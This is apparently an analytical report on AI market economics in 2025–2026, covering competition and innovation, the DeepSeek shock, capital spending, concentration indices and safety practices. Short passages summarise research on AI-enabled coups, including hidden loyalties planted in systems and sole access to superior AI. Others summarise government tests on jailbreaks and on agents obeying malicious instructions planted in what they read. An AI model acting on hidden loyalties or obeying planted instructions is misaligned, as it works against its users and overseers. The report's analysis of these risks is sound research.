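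Aghion and colleagues found an inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation among about 300 listed British firms between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition as one minus the industry's average profit margin. Innovation peaked at a margin of around 5%. The pattern may not be universal. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers.

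Margins can't show whether AI is before the peak, where more competition increases innovation, or past it, where more competition reduces innovation. Anthropic's third-quarter operating margin of minus 3% would put AI past the peak, but its adjusted margin of 15% would put AI before it. Research spending also lowers a developer's margin, so a company that invests heavily looks as if it faces fierce competition even when it doesn't.

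Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep overtaking one another, so they resemble evenly matched firms, which the theory expects to invest more as competition increases. The open-weight developers a few months behind resemble followers, which it expects to invest less. Yet they have kept releasing models, perhaps because copying is cheap or because someone else is funding them.

The theory fits AI imperfectly in two other ways. It assumes that a leader never innovates, because a follower would automatically learn the leader's old technology and the gap would stay at one step, whereas AI leaders train new models all the time. It also assumes that every firm can pay for the research it wants to do, so it explains why a developer would want to spend more but not whether anyone would lend it the money.

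Some investors are convinced that developers can escape falling margins by building more capable models. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which had already put roughly $1.5 billion into Anthropic before its listing, told Reuters that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier", Khaleej Times reports.

### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. OpenAI had first released a version of o1 only four months earlier, and R1 cost less than a twentieth as much per token. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors feared that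 developers would need fewer chips and would struggle to earn back what they spent on them.

Technology companies raised their spending anyway. Eight days after the fall, Alphabet, Google's parent, said it would spend about $75 billion on capital projects in 2025, up from $52.5 billion in 2024. By October it had raised the plan to between $91 billion and $93 billion. Private investors also kept funding AI developers. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, nearly twice its valuation in October 2024.

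Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, explained the response with the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total demand for it. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed this with coal in the 19th century. Microsoft sells computing power, so Nadella had a commercial interest in this explanation, but the next year's spending was consistent with it.

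The R1 episode is strong evidence that one cheap, close rival is not enough to stop investment. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a long period of low margins. The companies had made many of their plans before R1 appeared, and nobody knows how much they would have spent without it. AI revenue was also growing so fast that investors hardly cared about developers' margins yet.

AI shares also fell in July 2026, after Moonshot released its cheaper Kimi K3 model. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) likens this fall to the one after R1.

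### Spending while prices fell

The biggest technology companies planned to spend far more in 2026 than in 2025, even as the average price of AI fell by about half. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon expected to spend $220 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion, a total of up to $828 billion. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that five companies, with Oracle in place of SpaceX, spent $230.4 billion in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier.

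These totals are a poor measure of investment in more capable models, because data centres serve customers as well as train new models. If lower prices greatly increase usage, companies need more data centres even if they train smaller models. Spending on research computing is a better measure. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware estimate given earlier. That is about two and a half times its total computing bill a year earlier, which also included serving customers.

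Anthropic's research spending rose steeply while prices were falling. But its margins before research costs were also rising, from 12% to 85%, so this doesn't show how a developer behaves when its margins shrink. The first sign of a squeeze came in the third quarter, too late to affect most spending plans for 2026.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors turned against AI spending in late 2026, although cheap models were not their main reason. On October 30, after several technology companies reported their results, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Shares fell again after the November 3 midterm elections, when Democrats made large gains and voters in many places backed limits on data centres. By November 25 an index of chip makers had fallen more than 43% from its June record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Other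 reasons included higher interest rates, rising debt and the brief departure of Nvidia's chief executive. The market recovered some of the loss at the end of November.

Few companies had changed their plans by early December. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion, roughly 3% of its planned spending for 2026, because smaller cloud companies were late in building data centres for it, according to ServerNews' *У необлачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД*, a Russian report. Microsoft also withdrew from a planned project in West Virginia and cancelled a deal of about $3 billion in Britain, where a grid connection had slipped into the 2030s. Both cancellations are reported in 凤凰网's *逐步终止！美国科技巨头，大动作* (2026), a repost of a Chinese newspaper article that cites foreign media, so they deserve some caution. None of the reported reasons involves the price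 of AI models.

Forecasters still expected spending to grow. The credit rating agency Moody's said on November 30 that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave would together spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, up from $800 billion in 2026, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026) reports. JPMorgan, cited in the same article, expected all AI-related capital spending to reach $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off. Fund managers were less confident. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS.

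Shortages may explain why falling share prices had so little effect on spending. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that manufacturers had sold nearly all of their AI memory chips for 2027 and 2028. Connecting a data centre to the electricity grid can also take years. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites UBS analysts' estimate that construction pauses could put around 30% of the data-centre capacity expected in the US in 2028 at risk. If companies want to build more than chip makers and power suppliers can deliver, investors' doubts first reduce the backlog of orders, and construction slows only once demand falls below supply.

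Rising borrowing costs affected weak companies much more than strong ones. The German article *KI-Anleihen* explains that Meta's borrowing cost on a long-term bond, relative to US government debt, was about 0.9 percentage points higher in November than in April. On a $25 billion bond sale, that would add $225 million a year in interest, a tiny sum for a company spending up to $145 billion on equipment. CoreWeave's bonds, by contrast, were yielding almost 18%, and the company said it would borrow against its customers' contracts instead of selling regular bonds at current prices.

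Developers can feel that pressure even if their own finances are sound. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its computing suppliers depend on outside financing, and that if this becomes unavailable, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", as quoted in Khaleej Times. OpenAI has had the most trouble raising money of any developer so far. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after some large investors showed little enthusiasm, according to reports summarised in The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 billion*. It still had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter, so the smaller round didn't force it to cut training immediately.

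The payback argument may still prove right, because OpenAI's difficulties began only that autumn and investors usually take more than a few weeks to change a company's plans. On the evidence so far, higher interest rates and local opposition to data centres threatened spending more than falling AI prices did.

### Investors who don't need profits from models

Some of the biggest spenders, such as Google and Meta, could keep training models for years without earning a profit on them, because they use AI to protect their search and social media businesses. If Google lost $20 billion on a model that kept people using its search engine, the model might still be a good investment. Lu Zhang, who runs the investment firm Fusion Fund, told Investing News Network that the largest technology companies "have to invest" because they can't risk letting a competitor control access to computing power.

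Chip makers gain from training no matter who pays for it. Nvidia agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell, and it offered to guarantee part of the financing for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. But Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, reports that Nvidia reduced the guarantee from an initial commitment of as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion. Chip makers also need their customers to earn money eventually, or those customers will stop buying chips.

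Governments may want AI for military power, economic growth or independence from foreign suppliers. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were due to lead OpenAI's reduced funding round, though they may want a normal financial return as well as influence. Public funding has mostly been much smaller than private spending. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres, about a tenth of what Amazon alone planned to spend in 2026.

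Governments might also support private AI investment if a sharp fall in spending threatened to cause a recession, whatever they thought about the technology. Oxford Economics estimates that AI accounts for about a third of recent US economic growth (reported in CNA, *October dive for AI-related shares tests broader US stock market's resilience*, 2026).

A margin squeeze would therefore slow OpenAI and Anthropic well before it slowed Google, Meta or a state-backed laboratory.

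### Whether slower investment would make AI safer

Slower investment gives researchers more time to learn how to control powerful models, but perhaps not much more. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. In the payback example, the shorter lead cut the largest affordable training run from $5.4 billion to $3.0 billion. If developers cut their computing power in the same proportion and it then grew at the rate Epoch AI estimated, they would reach any given size of training run about five months later. The delay would keep growing only if budgets also grew more slowly from then on. Developers might find cheaper ways to train, which would shorten the delay.

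Whether those months help safety depends on what else the developer gives up. If chips are the main limit on making models more capable and researchers' time is the main limit on safety, a shortage of chips slows capability work more than safety work, which is good for safety. A shortage of money could do the opposite, because a developer with long chip contracts can cut its safety team more easily than its chips.

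A sudden crash would probably be worse for safety than a gradual slowdown, because teams would break up quickly and bankrupt cloud companies might rent out or sell their chips cheaply. The price of bandwidth collapsed in a similar way after the internet bubble burst in the early 2000s, because telecoms companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. Cheap computing would help academic safety researchers, who are often short of it, but it would also make large training runs affordable for developers with no safety staff.

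If falling margins slowed only OpenAI and Anthropic, another developer could also take the lead. A five-month delay at the frontier would give open-weight developers enough time to close their four-month gap if they kept their pace, though any that rely on copying closed models would soon have less to copy. Google and Meta don't depend on such copying.

In Gan's model of three racing developers, a common pace reduced the chance of catastrophe about four times as much as one developer slowing down alone. A margin squeeze falls between the two, since it slows several companies but leaves the richest free to continue. It would come closer to a common pace if the richest companies' shareholders also pressed them to spend less. In Bank of America's November survey, only 16% of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020.

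## Whether smaller rents limit the power of leading AI companies

Even if cheap models hardly slow AI development, they could change who benefits from it and who controls it. On the restraint view, developers with smaller rents have less power, but falling prices weaken some sources of that power much more than others. These sources include a developer's money, its political spending, its customers' dependence on it, and its control of the strongest systems.

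### Why concentrated power is a safety matter

Most work on AI safety deals with accidents and misuse by outsiders, but some researchers also worry about the people who control the most capable systems. Until now, anyone seizing a country by force has needed the cooperation of many others. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could slowly weaken people's influence over their institutions, describes two ways the need for cooperation restrains governments. Soldiers and police may overthrow a government that mistreats the people they come from, or let others overthrow it. They can also refuse orders. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both restraints.

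In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, examined how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Developers could hide loyalties in systems that armies and governments later adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of models that companies use only internally, gives a hypothetical example of sole access in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of their company's next model and begin using it to gain power. Nobody is known to have tried this, and it is uncertain how capable the AI would have to be.

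Extreme wealth is a related worry. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, and that they do so before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. The share would depend on the company's profit relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

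| Part of the company's profit, as a share of gross world product | Share given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The Windfall Clause gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in a $268 trillion world economy and, under the clause it proposes, gives away about $488 billion, or a tenth of its profit. If a price war halved the same profit, customers would keep $2.5 trillion, about five times as much. Price competition would spread more of the gains than the clause, but only among people who buy AI. A company could also pay everything it owed under the clause and still be the only one with the strongest AI.

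### Money and customers' dependence

The restraint view is most convincing about money, because customers keep what a developer gives up by cutting its prices. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million. But some of that went to large buyers. The five largest customers, which include Meta, accounted for 21% of revenue, so they kept about $126 million if savings were proportional to spending.

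Rents can also disappear quickly. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but that a year later 14 companies had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. Some of these companies let anyone download their models. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of one more unit. They wrote that there would be little reason to worry about concentration if competition stayed that fierce.

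That competition partly depends on companies continuing to release open models. Alderson warns that without them, a small group of Western and Chinese laboratories could keep much of the benefit that users now receive. He notes that Alibaba increasingly offers its models only through its own service, and that Moonshot and the French developer Mistral have added restrictive conditions to their licences.

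Having several good models to choose from also makes customers less dependent on any one developer. A business that can switch models by changing two lines of code can easily leave a developer that raises its price or changes its terms. Open-weight models protect customers further, because a downloaded copy keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt or cuts off service. Artzi adds that a variety of models may guard against everyone relying on a single way of thinking, and that models small enough to run on people's own devices help protect their privacy.

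Low prices alone do not limit a leading AI company's power. A developer could sell below cost until its rivals gave up, leaving customers with no alternative. In the early Brookings version of *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Korinek and Vipra advise regulators to watch for such predatory pricing and for lobbying meant to keep new companies out.

### Political spending

AI companies and their backers put a lot of money into the 2026 US elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that favors national AI rules over separate state laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta reportedly planned to spend $65 million on state politics. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. These figures date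 from early in the campaign, so they probably understate the final totals.

Lower margins would do little to limit such spending. Anthropic's $20 million equalled about nine hours of its revenue at that quarter's rate, and the company gave it while making an operating loss. Meta can pay from its advertising profits, and venture investors from their own wealth.

Thin margins could even make political spending more attractive. The economist Luigi Zingales argues that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to acquire political power, a point that Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies to the AI supply chain. Losing market power to cheap rivals reduces the means a little, but it adds a motive to seek rules against those rivals. Suppose such a rule would restore $600 million of revenue a quarter, or $2.4 billion a year. A $20 million donation would then pay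 for itself within a year if it raised the rule's chance of passing by about 0.8 percentage points. Any developer losing sales to cheap rivals has this incentive, whatever its actual reasons for donating. (Anthropic's chief executive says he opposes a ban on open models.)

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the similar concern that leading companies could use temporary influence to shape regulation and make their advantage permanent. A developer that expects its lead to last only a few months has a reason to do this quickly.

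### Control of the strongest systems

A developer can control the strongest system while earning very little. OpenAI had almost no revenue when it held back GPT-4, and Anthropic had just made a quarterly loss when it decided which companies could use Mythos Preview. DeepSeek's low prices did not weaken Anthropic's control over that decision.

Low prices might even lead developers to keep more of their best AI work inside the company. Suppose a developer is short of chips. If an hour of chip time earns $6 of gross profit from customers, and the developer thinks the same hour is worth $4 to its own researchers, it sells the hour. If a price war cuts the gross profit to $2, it does better to use the hour for research. This only works while the developer has enough money from elsewhere to pay for the chips, as Anthropic did in late 2026. A developer short of cash would have to sell the hour anyway.

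Internal use matters because a developer with better models than its rivals can use them to build the next model faster, so its lead may grow. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. If a four-month lead grew by 10% a month, it would exceed twelve months after a year. At 1% a month, it would reach only about four and a half months. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to close this loop and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not.

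Outside measurements so far show no clear sign of a widening lead, but they cover only models that outsiders can test. An unreleased model could be much further ahead.

Smaller rents could still weaken this source of power by leaving a developer less money for research. On the evidence so far, that would slow OpenAI and Anthropic well before it slowed Google or Meta, so control of the strongest systems might pass to a richer company.

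### Where the rents go

Money that developers lose can also end up with their suppliers. For the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, a gross margin of 74.8% and an operating profit of $77.5 billion. That profit was more than four and a half times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Nvidia's operating margin was 67%, up from 63% a year earlier, although the average price businesses paid for AI had fallen by about half since the spring.

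If the windfall clause applied to chip makers, Nvidia would already owe about $1.4 billion a year. Its net profit of $65.3 billion for the quarter equals an annual rate of about $261 billion, or more than 0.2% of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies usually at the centre of worries about AI wealth, would owe nothing.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

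Index = sum of the squares of each company's percentage share

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, one company with the whole market scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for many stages of the AI supply chain, mostly from 2025 market data, though the figure for model use dates from July 2026. For some stages, Akimitsu gives only the leading company's share. In AI chips, that share is 86%, which implies an index of at least 7,396.

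| Stage | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI chips | 86% | at least 7,396 | 1.4 at most |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |

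A policy brief from the OECD similarly finds that the market for AI models has been dynamic, while risks to competition persist elsewhere in the supply chain. But Akimitsu's figure for models makes that market look more competitive than it is, because it measures usage on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models and so makes switching especially easy. On Vercel, another such platform, Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of spending in August, TechCentral.ie reports. That share alone puts the index above 4,000 when it is measured by spending.

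Nvidia's high profits do not give it the same kind of power as a leading developer. It can influence who gets scarce chips first, and it has bought shares in Anthropic. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026), a Turkish report, notes that Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. But the coup scenarios require control of the strongest AI systems, which Nvidia does not have. Artzi points out that Nvidia also gains when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips.

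Chips are going to a wider range of buyers. Nvidia's data-centre sales to the largest cloud companies rose 71% in a year to $60.1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Its sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses nearly tripled to $47.5 billion. Nvidia's rents are not secure either, because it has promised its suppliers $390 billion, mostly for future purchases, and would struggle to use what it had ordered if demand for chips collapsed.

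### Google and Amazon

Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. When a business buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon takes a fee. Anthropic also pays Amazon for computing, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic gains value if Anthropic does well.

A price war hurts Anthropic more than it hurts its partners Google and Amazon. If Anthropic cut all its prices by 20% and usage stayed the same, it would lose a fifth of its revenue but still owe Google and Amazon the same minimum payments. The partners would lose some fees and some of the value of their Anthropic shares. If customers moved to open models running on Amazon's or Google's clouds, the partners would recover part of that loss.

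Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic but have little direct control over it, since its founders hold a majority of the votes on general matters. Their influence comes mainly from supplying chips that Anthropic cannot quickly replace. These ties also expose Google and Amazon to risk. According to TechCentral.ie, the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected, in which share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay, and the revenue these companies had promised one another would not arrive.

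### Whether thin margins leave fewer developers

If developers can't cover their fixed costs, some will drop out. A rough formula gives the number that a market can support:

Number of developers = total yearly gross profit ÷ yearly cost of staying at the frontier

Suppose all developers together earn $60 billion a year in gross profit (revenue minus serving costs), and each needs $10 billion a year for research and training. The market can support six developers. If a price war halves the gross profit, it can support three. If gross profit instead doubles while the cost of staying at the frontier triples, the number falls from six to four. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier training had been tripling every year. They could not tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

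AI has been compared with the online platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered, competed fiercely and lost money for years, each hoping to dominate the market eventually. When the losses became unsustainable, one or a few survived and began to earn monopoly rents. If AI follows the same path, thin margins now could lead to larger rents later. The comparison is imperfect, because a person gains little from other people using the same chatbot, whereas a social network is useless without other users. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) expected the market for the most capable models to concentrate but competition behind the frontier to stay intense.

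Some consolidation has already happened. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a model developer, and paid Inflection $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the growing cost of frontier models played an important role in these deals. xAI began as an independent company in 2023 and now belongs to SpaceX.

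How a developer's failure affects market concentration depends on where its customers go. Suppose two conglomerates each have 25% of the market, and three pure-play developers have 20%, 20% and 10%.

| Case | Shares | Index | Equal-sized companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25, 25, 20, 20, 10 | 2,150 | 4.7 |
| Pure-play developers fail and conglomerates take their customers | 50, 50 | 5,000 | 2.0 |
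| Each conglomerate buys one of the larger pure-play developers | 45, 45, 10 | 4,150 | 2.4 |
| Pure-play developers fail and ten small hosts of open models take their customers | 25, 25, and ten with 5 each | 1,500 | 6.7 |

Cheap open models can therefore make the market more or less concentrated. Even the last case is less reassuring if all ten hosts run the same company's model, because the shares counted by developer would be 50%, 25% and 25%, and the index would be 3,750. But the index would overstate the power of the open model's developer, which can't withdraw the copies that the hosts already have.

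Merger law might not stop conglomerates from buying their rivals. American companies can defend a takeover by showing that the target would otherwise fail, which is easier after a long price war. Anthropic and OpenAI had too much cash in late 2026 for this to be an immediate concern, but smaller developers are in more danger.

### The dangers of many weaker developers

If smaller margins do spread power among more companies, the danger of a coup may fall while other dangers grow. More companies would have dangerous models, and some would have weaker security or less careful managers. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, through an accident or misuse. The chance that at least one does so is about 3% with three developers and about 18% with twenty. Having twenty developers instead of three would then be safer overall only if it reduced the yearly chance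 of a small group seizing power by more than about 15 percentage points.

If each developer's chance of disaster were 0.1%, the same change would add only about 1.7 points. People who worry most about misuse and loss of control therefore tend to prefer fewer developers, while people who trust ordinary safeguards but fear those in charge tend to prefer more. The example assumes that every developer is equally dangerous and that their accidents are unrelated. It also leaves out the possibility that several strong developers could detect or resist an attempt by one of them to seize power.

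Spreading AI among companies doesn't necessarily spread it among countries. Akimitsu's index for developers of frontier models is around 500 when calculated by company. When calculated by the developers' countries, it was about 2,980 in 2023 and 5,540 in the first seven months of 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 48% of these models and American ones 41%.

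A government may influence all the developers in its country, however many there are. Artzi thinks outsiders probably cannot tell how financially independent Chinese laboratories are of the state. If these laboratories' cheap models take rents from American companies, some of the power those companies lose could pass to the Chinese government. But it would have limited influence over users abroad who run their own copies of open models.

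Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest reducing the danger of sole access, without giving everyone the strongest models, by having developers share their most powerful capabilities with several independent parties, such as different branches of government. Outsiders would also check the models for hidden loyalties. A developer with high margins could do this as easily as one with low margins, and a price war would not make either do it.

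## Whether price competition moves users to developers with weaker safety practices

The squeeze view also holds that low prices draw customers to developers with weaker safety practices. That would raise the risk only if customers are moving, the developers they move to have weaker practices, and those practices matter for the kind of work the customers move.

### How far usage has moved

The most quoted figures come from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. Its AI Gateway passes requests from customers' software to hundreds of models, and Vercel publishes each developer's share every month. The table draws on Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

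| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% (later revised to 13%) | under 4% | 61% |
| June | 29% | under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |

Open models reached more than 71% of tokens and about 23% of spending in September, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*.

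Up to July, open models on Vercel's gateway gained share mostly by taking new work, rather than work that closed models already had. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index June 2026* (2026) reports that total tokens grew 20% in May, and later editions report growth of 29% in June and 59% in July. For every 100 tokens the gateway handled in April, it handled about 246 in July. Closed models' part rose from 87 or 89 tokens to about 157, so their usage grew by roughly 80% while their share shrank.

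Google is the exception. Its share of the gateway's tokens fell from 24% to 10.7% in July. Because the gateway grew, the amount of text Google processed fell by less, almost 30%. Vercel says most of the lost share went to DeepSeek, largely in personal assistants and other consumer-facing work. Anthropic's volume grew by about half in the same month.

Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway then fell to about 32% in Vercel's November index, half its December 2025 share, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. Since its share was still 64% in August, nearly all of the fall came in about two months. Anthropic's own price cuts can't explain much of it. Even if it had cut every price by 20% in September and kept all its usage, its share would have slipped only to about 59%. OpenAI gained just six percentage points over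 the period, so most of the share Anthropic lost went to other sellers.

### What the samples leave out

Gateway customers are unusually willing to switch because gateways are designed to make switching easy. Clubic reports that three quarters of the teams using a model moved to another within a month of its peak, and that six in ten changed developer. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), a survey of 150 technical leaders by an investor in Anthropic, found that only 11% had changed provider in a year. It also found that open models' share of business workloads had fallen from 19% to 13% in six months. The market has changed since the survey, but gateway customers already differed from the technical leaders surveyed.

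OpenRouter's figures look similar to Vercel's. Key4biz's *Le aziende Usa virano sull'AI open-weight* reports that several Chinese models are among its most used by tokens. *Model release exhaustion* (Tunguz, 2026) calculates that the models behind about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic in one August week cost around 50 cents per million tokens on average, compared with $20 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Tunguz also points out that the rankings omit everything customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenRouter's usage also differs from most companies' AI spending, because creative roleplay is one of its most popular uses.

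Direct purchases are a big omission. In a survey of large companies, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* put OpenAI's share of their AI spending at about 56%. On Vercel's gateway in December 2025 it was about 9%. (The investment firm behind the survey, Andreessen Horowitz, owns shares in OpenAI, but that is unlikely to account for a sixfold difference.)

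Payment records give less cause for concern. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 5.8% of American businesses that paid for AI in June used a platform serving many models, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp treats this as an imperfect proxy for using open or Chinese models. The 3.6% given earlier, also from Ramp's data, seems to use a different count. Of the businesses on these platforms, 93% also paid Anthropic and 86% paid OpenAI. These businesses spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, 23 times as much as the typical business. Ramp interprets this to mean that cheap models let heavy users do more, and that these users aren't cutting back on expensive models.

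Later figures from Ramp are weaker for Anthropic and OpenAI, though nothing like the fall on Vercel's gateway. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that businesses' spending on tokens rose by 0.5% at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI in October. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose by $10 billion that month. So the collapse in its gateway share either reflects a small group of customers who switch readily or has not yet affected its revenue.

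None of these sources covers companies that download a model and run it on their own machines. AT&T already runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year, Key4biz reports, citing the Financial Times. If many large companies do the same, every sample understates the shift.

### Why shares of tokens and money differ

Open models are cheap, so a large share of text brings in a small share of money. The two shares are enough to work out the difference in price:

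Relative price of open models = (open share of spending ÷ open share of tokens) ÷ (closed share of spending ÷ closed share of tokens)

For August this gives (14 ÷ 56) ÷ (86 ÷ 44), or about 0.13, so an average token from an open model cost roughly an eighth as much as one from a closed model. Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, but big customers of closed developers get discounts, so the true gap is probably smaller.

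Which share matters depends on the concern. Spending is the better measure of whether careful developers can pay for their safety work. Tokens are closer to measuring how much AI use takes place under each developer's safeguards, although a long, routine document uses more tokens than a short request for help with a weapon. For some purposes, the number of users would be better than either. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open model in June, when open models had 29% of tokens.

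In the July data, Vercel's open category also counted only four developers, all Chinese companies that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name). It left out open models from Mistral, Nvidia and Meta, so the figures measure a move to a few Chinese companies rather than the use of open models in general.

### Whether the cheaper developers are less careful

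The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, has a panel of experts grade developers on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of systems much more capable than people.

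The gap in the index doesn't follow national borders, because two American companies, Meta and xAI, are on the same side of it as the three Chinese ones. Both American companies were charging less than Anthropic by July 2026. Price and grade correlate fairly well, but eight companies are too few to prove much. The index also partly rewards disclosure, so a developer that tests its models thoroughly and publishes nothing would still score badly.

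Tests of the models themselves avoid that problem. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they read.

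These differences are large. A rival government's interest in them doesn't make them wrong, but the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, used them to promote American models. The tests also predate DeepSeek's V4, so the results may not apply to the models customers were buying in 2026.

Models from careful developers are not completely safe either. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. The systems differed in how much effort this took. For one category of biological misuse, the time the institute's experts needed rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart. That increase would stop many amateurs, though probably not a well-funded team.

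Safety practices vary about as much among Western open-weight developers as among other developers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, noted that Meta released its most advanced open models without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but no tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI was more careful with its open models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. It postponed the release for further tests and trained a copy to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user could do with it. It concluded that even this copy did not reach the "High" capability level in its policy.

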